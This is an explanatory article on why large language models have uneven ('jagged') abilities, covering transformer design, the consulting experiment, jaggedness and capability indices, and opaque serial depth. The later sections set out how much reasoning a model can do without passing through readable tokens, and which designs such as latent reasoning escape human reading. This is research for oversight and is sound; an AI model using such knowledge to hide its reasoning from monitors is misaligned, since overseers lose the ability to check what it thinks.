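# Jagged abilities of large language models: is their processing wide but shallow compared with human expertise?

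## What do "jagged" and "wide but shallow" mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web, and the finished model powers products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models' abilities are uneven in surprising ways. By early 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but still failed at some tasks that look simple. barnoldlaw (2026), in *AI Safety*, quotes both findings from the second International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the field that calls this performance "jagged".

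Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks, judged against the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Without that comparison the word would mean little, since any machine is better at some things than at others. One proposed explanation is that models are "wide but shallow", meaning that they take in a great deal at once but develop each line of thought less than a human expert would. People use that phrase for at least three different claims, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how the models work.

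### How a transformer produces text

Almost every current large language model is a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major frontier model released in 2025 and 2026 with open weights (which anyone can download) uses a version of this design.

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of stages called layers. DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, has 61 layers according to the machine-learning writer Raschka, and other large models often have about a hundred. Each layer begins with an operation called attention. In these models, attention gives each position in the text a weighted mix of information from itself and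 earlier positions. A simpler network, the feed-forward block, then processes each position separately.

The arithmetic of attention is short. At each position t the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies the query at t with the key at every position t′ up to and including t, which gives one score per position, and rescales the scores into positive weights a(t, t′) that add up to one. The result is a weighted average of the values:

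output(t) = Σ a(t, t′) · v(t′), summed over all t′ ≤ t

Lockwood, who writes on supercomputing, points out two limits in this arrangement. Because the weights add up to one, more attention to one word means less to others. The output is also a single list of fixed length, no matter how many relationships it has to record. In Lockwood's example, the model must record both that a lawyer, not a company, won and that "her" refers to the lawyer. Designers reduce these limits by running several attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

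After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

Within a layer, the computer can handle all positions of the input at the same time, because each position draws only on the finished results of the layer below. The layers themselves have to wait for each other. So a 200-page contract passes through exactly as many layers as a one-line question: a longer input adds work that the machine can do side by side, but no further steps in sequence. The now standard "mixture of experts" design also adds size without adding steps. It replaces the feed-forward block in a layer with many alternative blocks and uses only a few of them for any given token. (These "experts" are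 parts of the network and have nothing to do with professions.)

Developers favor designs with few steps in sequence because only those make it affordable to train on so much text, according to Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The chips that train language models are powerful because they do a huge number of calculations in parallel. They lose this advantage when one calculation has to wait for another, as when A and B must be added to get C before the next calculation can use C. Shah calls this a strong structural and economic reason to expect that models will keep this design, at least for the first and largest phase of training.

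A model can get around the limit by writing text. Within a forward pass, information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one, but each token the model writes enters the next pass at the bottom layer. To multiply 37 by 48 without writing any steps, a model must finish the whole calculation between the first layer and the last. If it writes down that 37 times 40 is 1,480 and 37 times 8 is 296, the next pass only has to add them. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. Shah describes it as a kind of working memory, and argues that a transformer has to use it for sufficiently hard tasks.

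Agents, which are models that a program runs in a loop with tools, extend the same trick. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model processes as more tokens before continuing. The programmer Willison describes coding agents as good at "running tools in the loop".

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

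The observation is older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers can reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. He argued that natural selection has had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving and perhaps less than 100,000 to refine abstract thought, so the older skills feel effortless to people and are hard to copy. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes what AI researchers find worthwhile to work on and can't be used to predict which problems will be hard for AI.

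Moravec contrasted abstract thought with physical skills, but language models proved uneven even within ordinary office work. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues released a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, on an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the researchers gave the consultants a baseline test, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief introduction to writing prompts. One kind of task concerned a new product and its launch, and required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with subtle clues in interview notes.

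On the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. On the brand case, consultants did worse with GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

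The researchers picture this as a frontier with an irregular edge. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it, and professionals get no obvious signal of which side they are on. The experiment best supports the second point, because the participants were experienced and had an incentive to do well at something close to their daily work. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves. The accuracy figures are for consultants using AI, so they reflect both GPT-4's errors and the consultants' readiness to trust it. Comparing two kinds of task also cannot show how often work falls outside the frontier. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, three years before the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, so the figures do not show where the edge lies for its successors.

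The variant "jagged intelligence" dates from July 25, 2024. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits it to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving. But posts that O'Toole (2026) collected in *Phrase*, for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, show that Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied three minutes after Karpathy announced the term with a link to their paper on the "jagged frontier". Twenty minutes later Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

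Karpathy's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that could solve complex math problems but thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe, and counted two r's in "barrier". It also describes models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. Some of these failures have little to do with width or depth, so a single explanation may not account for all the gaps. For example, a model receives "barrier" as one or more tokens instead of seven letters, so it can only count the r's if it has learned how the word is spelled.

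Karpathy contrasted LLMs with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, similarly argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas an AI's does not. A client who sees a lawyer draft a good merger agreement can safely assume that the lawyer can also number its clauses. Much of how people judge competence, from job interviews to exams, depends on such inferences.

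Researchers disagree about whether the unevenness is fundamental. In 2024, Karpathy did not think it was. He thought the models mainly lacked "cognitive self-knowledge", a sense of what they can and cannot do, and that better methods in the later stages of training could supply it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite view in the fall of 2025. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing".

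Some apparent jaggedness also comes from comparing products that run on different models. Willison relays a later remark of Karpathy's that OpenAI's free voice mode would fumble the dumbest questions while its most expensive coding product worked for an hour and coherently restructured an entire code base. The voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Jaggedness proper is unevenness within a single model, so researchers who build an index of it have to test the same model across many tasks.

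### Three claims in one phrase

*Opaque serial depth*, a short technical note by japhba, attributes the description "wide but shallow" to Shah's interview. But in the exchange on this point, the host, Rob Wiblin, offered the summary and used the words the other way around, calling a model's thought "very deep" because it can have many things in mind at one time. Shah agreed with the substance and added that technical people might swap "wide" and "deep". In the technical usage, width is the amount of work done in parallel, and depth is the number of steps that must follow one another.

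"Shallow" can describe what a model knows, how it computes, or how thorough its finished work is. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 200-page supply contract and asks what could go wrong for the buyer.

Applied to knowledge, "wide but shallow" means that a model has some familiarity with every field but knows each less well than a specialist. It would know what a cap on liability is and how such caps usually work, but it might not know how one state's courts treat them when the supplier has been grossly negligent. Northeastern University's *Depth Over Breadth* (2026) uses the words this way, with breadth meaning the range of tasks one model can do and depth meaning the industry-specific knowledge that the public internet does not supply. A plausible explanation is that specialist knowledge appears rarely online, so models learn it badly. Dubach's *The Impossible Backhand* cites 2023 work by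 Kandpal and colleagues, which found that a model's ability to answer a question depends on how many relevant documents its training data contained, and that the relationship is causal.

The "wide" half of this claim is also open to doubt. *Large language models are general but not that general* acknowledges that training on the public web made these models far more general than earlier programs that could only predict housing prices or play chess. But it argues that they are still much less general than people, because a model trained on the whole public web struggled to write in certain styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably.

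As a claim about computation, "wide but shallow" means that a forward pass does a great deal of work in parallel and little in sequence. Say the lawyer asks whether the buyer can recover losses from a late delivery. Clause 12 excludes "Indirect Losses", a definition in clause 1 refers to Schedule 4, Schedule 4 makes an exception for certain events, and an amendment at the back redefines those events. All 200 pages are available to the model at once, but it has to process clause 12 before it can look for the right definition, and find that definition before it can identify the relevant exception. Each step uses up some of the layers. The longest chain of steps that a model can take without passing through readable text is its opaque serial depth. This claim needs the least field evidence of the three, because in outline it follows from the model's design. However, the design alone is not enough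 to determine how much a trained model can accomplish within its layers, or how far a written chain of thought removes the limit.

The phrase can also mean that a model considers many aspects of a task but follows few of them to the end. The lawyer gets a memo that lists thirty risks with a sentence or two on each, but doesn't explain that the cap on liability, the short deadline for complaints and a gap in the insurance clause together leave the buyer with nothing if a shipment burns. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* reports on a research review that comes close to this claim. The review blames reasoning failures on "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking", though a lack of holistic planning would also count against the "wide" half. Lunt's *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* goes further and argues that the architecture of language models leaves them basically incapable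 of the kind of thinking that produces new insights.

The accuracy figures from the consulting experiment are consistent with three explanations of GPT-4's failure on the brand case. It looks like a failure of consideration, because GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet but did not follow up the clue in the interviews. But it could equally have been a failure of knowledge, if only someone who knew the trade would have understood the clue, or of computation, if the answer required more dependent steps than GPT-4 could perform.

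The three are separate claims, though the first could lead to the others. Taking few steps per pass could make a model pursue each issue only briefly, and so produce work that no specialist would sign, but only if written reasoning fails to make up the difference. A thin memo may also have other causes, such as what the training rewarded.

The three don't have to occur together, either. A network with thousands of layers, trained on ordinary web text and then trained further to follow every issue to its end, would trace each cross-reference and work out each consequence in its review. It could still miss that the courts of the relevant state refuse to enforce this kind of cap, because those cases hardly appear on the web. Only the claim about knowledge would be true of it. A transformer of the usual depth could learn every relevant judgment thoroughly and write fifty pages of notes before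 starting the memo. Each forward pass would still be short, but the notes would carry results from one pass to the next, so the memo would be both learned and thorough. In this case, only the claim about computation holds. If the network with thousands of layers had all the case law but was trained on the ratings of readers who like long lists of short points, it would produce thirty one-line warnings, although it has the knowledge and the computational steps to do better. A senior partner with twenty minutes before a call might write much the same memo.

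## How uneven are models compared with people?

In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that nobody had measured how jagged models are, and proposed a way to do it. Their paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compares a model with people on a list of tasks, then reduces the differences to one number, the jaggedness index J.

### The jaggedness index

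The first step in the comparison is choosing which tasks to include. One option is to follow psychologists' divisions of human cognition, such as memory, reasoning and world knowledge, which gives a manageable ten to twenty categories. But these may leave out abilities that people don't have, and nobody has established that a high score in one of them predicts useful work. A second option is to list practical skills like coding or writing, which mean more to someone choosing a product, but there are far too many of them. The US government lists 232 work activities, and the European Commission lists about 14,000 skills. A third option is to list what people use models for. This may suit policymakers best, but usage shifts with the economy, so the list would always be out of date.

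The second decision is whether to compare the model with a representative sample of adults or with experts at the task. Because every individual has strengths and weaknesses, Morris and colleagues use group averages. A model counts as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as people.

For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

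z(i) = (x(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i)

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, that puts it ahead of about 84% of people. One wildly superhuman result could swamp all the others, so the method clips every z-score at a limit C, for example 3 in either direction. J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ over all N tasks:

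J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z′(i) − mean z′)² )

J is zero if the model beats or trails people by the same margin at everything. J can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question math exam for American high-school students who did well in an earlier contest. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker must infer a rule from a few colored grids.

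| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (human mean 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Math z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (human mean 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). Gemini 2.5 Pro was roughly in the top 3% of the human group at math and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so its profile was more even.

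Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tests can't support much more. The tests don't measure writing, planning or any other ability, and J depends heavily on which tests are included. With nine math tests that gave the same result and one set of puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90. It would look as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro while being just as bad at the puzzles as before.

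The human baselines also differ, because the math baseline comes from contest students, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, and the puzzle baseline comes from people in general. Most adults would solve few or no AIME questions, so measured against them, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in math. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the models hadn't changed.

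In the published example, no score reaches the limit, so clipping has no effect. If models were compared with ordinary adults, clipping would largely determine the result, because the math scores could be many times higher without it. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile would make C 2.3, and the 99.9th would make it 3.1. Clipping also reduces J to zero once a model is more than C standard deviations above people at every task, even if the model is slightly better than the best humans at one task and far better at another.

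A model that made no mistakes on AIME or ARC-AGI-1 would still have a J of about 0.47, because a perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. The human average is about 42% on AIME and 64% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves less room above it on ARC-AGI-1. Near-perfect scores are no longer a remote possibility. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

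Some of the unevenness in any profile is noise. One more correct answer on AIME raises the math z-score by 0.29, which changes J by 0.14. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategy games, has an index that corrects for such noise. It predicts a model's strength at each game from its results at similar games, measures how far the real results depart from the predictions, and subtracts the part expected from sampling error. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that leaves 0.05, about the size of the index's own error. But the index has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a model is erratic by human standards.

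### Are individual people any smoother?

A J of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing the J of an individual person. The group average hides how uneven each person is, because people who are good at math and bad at puzzles cancel out people with the opposite profile.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for no relationship to −1 for perfect opposition. As a rough estimate, if people's scores on the two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 15 would be at least as lopsided as Gemini 3 Pro, which had a J of 0.91. Only about one in 400 would be at least as lopsided as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a J of 1.50.

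Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, seem to provide data for this comparison. They tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 cognitive functions, including judging whether one's own answer is right, working out what someone else believes, and planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks. They also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. They report an average score range across functions of 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models, and conclude that people perform much more stably.

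These figures don't measure what J measures. Li and colleagues used the average score of each of three human groups: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. The 9.44 appears to be the gap between the best and worst group on each function, averaged over the functions, and the 45.27 appears to be the same measure for the best and worst models. Neither can be the gap between one group's strongest and weakest functions. Li and colleagues credited people with 100 points on two functions because three people in a pilot study made no mistakes on them. The groups' overall scores were 62.7 to 66.7, so each group must have scored at least 33 points lower on some other function.

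Averaging also makes the human gap smaller. If scores followed a bell curve, individual people differed as much as individual models, and the three groups of people were equally able, the gap between the best and worst of 18 models would be expected to be about seven times the gap between the highest and lowest of three 12-person averages. The reported gap between models is less than five times the human gap. So the contrast is not evidence that people differ less from each other than models do, and it is even less informative about whether one person's abilities are more even than one model's.

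AwarenessBench is more useful for showing where models and people differ. On nine of the 13 functions compared, the highest model score beat all three human groups. On metacognition, which covers monitoring and judging one's own thinking, the lowest human group beat the median model by 18.1%, and on self-awareness by 50.6%. The second figure should carry less weight because the human self-awareness score combines only two functions, one of which is automatically set to 100. For several other functions, Li and colleagues removed every question that three earlier models all answered correctly, which makes those sets harder for models in particular. A better study would give a broad set of tests to several hundred people, calculate J for each person, and find where the models fall in that distribution.

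### Why one scale can still summarize the scores

Models that score well on one mainstream benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare models, tend to score well on others. This suggests that their unevenness is not random. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding.

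Epoch AI uses this regularity to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(b) · [C(m) − D(b)]))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model's expected score is 50%. A statistical procedure estimates all three from the benchmark results, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An increase in capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%, but on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, only from 39% to 59%.

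Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single scale captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores between models. The scale is a weighted sum of the scores, chosen by principal component analysis to capture as much of that variation as possible. All its weights were positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at working as agents but poor at vision and math from models with the opposite pattern. The models at the top of this second component were nearly all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

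Other estimates are higher. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share of the first factor at almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60%, so these estimates, taken at face value, would make models less uneven than people.

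This general factor shouldn't be taken at face value, because the samples mix old and new models, and newer models generally do better across tasks. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to engineers would also produce a very large general factor. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping data and that developers optimize for known benchmarks. When Krakauer used four benchmarks and looked at shorter periods, the first factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. In the later period, a second factor seemed to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". That would fit a wide-but-shallow account, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it.

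More fundamentally, a single common factor can explain all the variation among models even when their abilities are jagged compared with people's. Suppose three successive models score 30, 60 and 90 on a math test, and 10, 20 and 30 on a map-reading test on which nearly every person scores 95. The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation. Yet the newest model is excellent at math and far worse than most people at reading maps. The Epoch index would fit these scores by giving the map test a high D. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) states that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AIs on average, not for humans. If people were added to the data, they would find the map test easy and the math test hard, and no single ordering of difficulty would fit both people and models.

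*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmark designers, too, often calibrate their tests against earlier AI instead of people. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of a competent employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for staff.

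Models can also differ a lot on a benchmark after accounting for the common factor. If that factor explains 75% of the variation in scores, the typical residual is still half a standard deviation, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. In a sample that spans several years of progress, that can easily exceed the gap between two current rivals. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering Astra gets 164 and Fable 167. Astra's math score is 170, meaning it does as well on math benchmarks as a model with 170 points overall would be expected to do. The six-point gap between its math and software scores is almost a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

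We can't infer the cause of the factor from its size either. Epoch AI describes a "deep" possibility, in which one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. It also describes a "contingent" possibility, in which each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become outstanding at advanced math as a by-product.

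### When the worst case matters

Two people can agree on what a model does well and badly and still disagree about how capable it is, because one judges it by its best performance and the other by its worst. Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that each is right for different uses. Best-case performance matters when one success is enough. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 2% of its attempts, and a program can check proofs with little computation. With 200 independent attempts, the model has a 98% chance of finding at least one correct proof. The roughly 196 failures use some computing time but harm nobody.

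Worst-case performance matters when one failure can do irreversible damage. Coey's example is a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. A model that made a mistake this serious in one conversation per million would be extraordinarily reliable by most standards, but it would still make about a thousand such mistakes in a billion conversations.

Many jobs lie between these extremes because they consist of steps that must all succeed. Coey models this by multiplying the success rates of the steps. In a ten-step job, a model that succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 50% of the time at the tenth completes the whole job 46% of the time. A person who succeeds 95% of the time at each step completes it 60% of the time. If the person does the model's weak step and the model does the other nine, they complete it 87% of the time.

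That gain depends on knowing which step is the weak one, and the consultants in the Boston experiment often did not know. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very accurate on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it is unreliable. Benchmark averages are a poor guide to this. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) finds that models with nearly equal scores can differ in how reliably they answer reworded questions. J has the same limitation because it is calculated from one average per task.

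Coey also thinks that the gap between best and worst performance is growing, which seems to contradict the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91. Both could be true, because AIME scores cannot rise above 15 correct answers, so J does not reflect further improvement at the top but still reflects improvement at the bottom. In May 2026, Coey wrote that every model so far made basic mistakes on some tasks. By November, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining unevenness no longer consisted of simple errors, which made it harder to describe.

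Developers who judge a model by its weakest performance may notice dangerous abilities late, because by the time a very uneven model matches people at its worst task, it will be far beyond them at most others. The danger depends on which abilities are high and which are low, and J doesn't measure that. Coey gives the example of a model that is good at explaining biological weapons and bad at judging why someone is asking. Another model could have the same J because it is excellent at writing code and bad at telling jokes.

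A model's weak spots can offer some protection. Morris and colleagues point out that a biological attack or a major cyberattack requires several skills at once, so an improvement in a model's weakest abilities may be a more important warning than a further gain in its strongest ones. But the arithmetic of the ten-step job also applies to attackers, and a person working with the model who knows which step it can't do may be able to do that step themselves.

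## How many steps fit into one pass through a model?

A jaggedness index can show that a model's abilities are uneven, but not why. One possible reason is that the model's computation is shallow. Researchers can check much of this claim by theory alone, because a transformer's architecture limits how many steps it can run in sequence before it outputs a token.

### Up, forward, and back only through a token

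The computation can be drawn as a grid. Each column is a token, in reading order from left to right, and each row is a layer, with the first layer at the bottom. The cell for token 10 in layer 5 holds the numbers that layer 5 produced at that position. To compute them, the model can use only the layer-4 cells of tokens 1 to 10. Information can therefore move straight up, or up and to the right, but each move takes it one layer higher. In a model with 62 layers, it can make at most 62 moves, however many columns it crosses.

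At the top of the last column, the model produces a token, which starts a new column at the bottom of the grid. Information from higher layers can return to lower layers only through this token, which carries much less than a cell does. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, has 5,376 numbers in each cell, but it picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token can carry at most 18 bits of information (2^18 = 262,144).

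A model's earlier computation remains available after each token, though people sometimes conclude that the model starts again each time with only the text. The cells in earlier columns don't change when a new column is added, and the new column can read them. If the model worked out at token 400 that "Indirect Losses" include lost profits, it can use that result at token 900. Training encourages such preparation, because a change that makes the cells at token 400 more useful for predicting token 900 improves the model's training score, even if it doesn't help with token 401.

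But reading earlier cells does not lengthen the longest chain. Suppose the result at token 400 is ready in layer 50. Token 900 can first read it in layer 51, which leaves 12 layers to build on it. If the result is ready only in layer 62, the last layer, no later token can read it unless the model writes it down.

### Counting the steps

Layers are a crude unit for counting steps, because it isn't clear whether a small rescaling operation should count as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simpler one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a finer measure from the theory of computation, called circuit depth.

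A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, or gates. In this version, a gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With one processor for every gate, it is also the time the calculation takes. The depth of a network is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

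Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of length(P) )

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, any network would count as shallow, because a huge table could list the right output for every possible input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by marking the points in a computation that people can interpret, measuring the depth of each stretch between them, and taking the largest value. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

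They demonstrate the count on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. The four units work side by side, so this takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
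- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. The sums matter most in larger networks. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so a thousand numbers need 10 rounds and a million need 20.

A transformer does the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. Let L be the number of layers, D the count of numbers held at each position, and T the number of tokens. Every layer has to add up about D products, and attention also has to add up contributions from as many as T positions. The opaque serial depth is therefore

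O(L(log T + log D))

where O(…) means "at most some constant times this".

For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The factor of 20 arises because only 10 of the 62 layers attend to the whole text, and each sums over all positions twice. At the model's full length of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662. At about 1,000 tokens it is 11,522, so making the text 128 times as long raises the bound by about 1%.

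Each step in the depth of 11,662 is an operation on only one or two numbers, and an average layer uses almost 190 steps. So the number of layers, 62, is a better guide to how many times the model can look something up and then use the result.

### Designs with longer chains

The same method shows how much depends on the design.

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | O(L(log T + log D)) |
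| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning, with C unwritten steps | O(L · C · (log T + log D)) |
| Model with a lasting memory that nobody can read | no bound from L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next within the same layer, so information can move right without moving up. With 62 layers and 128,000 tokens, a chain could have about 128,000 links instead of 62. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final list of numbers back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so the route back down becomes wide, and people can no longer read what passes along it. A thousand such steps make the chain a thousand times longer. (Looped transformers, which repeat some layers before each token, multiply the depth by the number of repeats.)

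These bounds depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user's judgment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). A token counts as readable if the model first learned it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Developers must also not have added new symbols without human meaning, or altered the model to use its tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins, but tokens still count as readable if the model's written reasoning later turns into gibberish.

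Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. With these gates and some tighter bookkeeping, the bound for Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller relative of Gemma 3 27B, falls from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Applied to Gemma 3 27B, this comes to about 5,300, less than half of 11,662. The model is the same in both cases, so neither figure should be read as the number of steps it takes.

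The bound can be even looser for recurrent networks. Mamba, a recurrent design, normally processes tokens one at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that an equivalent calculation does most of the computation in parallel, with a depth only moderately greater than a transformer's.

A high count can also come from trivial work. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs an operation of about 100 steps that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. This adds about 12,200 steps to the count, although the operation uses nothing the model has learned and could hardly contain any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

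### When width can replace depth

Some tasks can be done in fewer sequential steps than they seem to need. Suppose 100,000 lockers each contain a slip of paper with the number of another locker. You start at one locker and want to know which one you'll reach after following 1,000 slips. On your own, you have to open 1,000 lockers one after another.

With a person at every locker, the group can work in rounds. In the first round, each person asks the person at the locker named on their slip what the slip there says, so everyone learns where two slips lead. In the second round, each person asks the person two slips ahead where two slips lead from there, so everyone learns where four slips lead. The reach doubles every round, to 1,024 slips after 10 rounds. To land on exactly 1,000, the person at the starting locker can combine jumps of 8, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 as they become available, still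 within 10 rounds. The group asks about a million questions, compared with the 1,000 lockers you would have opened alone, but it finishes in a hundredth of the rounds.

Attention suits this trick because all positions can look up other positions at the same time. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study it with strings of letters. The model starts at the last letter. In each hop, it finds the previous place where its current letter occurred and moves to the letter that follows it there. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to a "b", and a second hop leads to a "c". The researchers prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can make k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000 hops.

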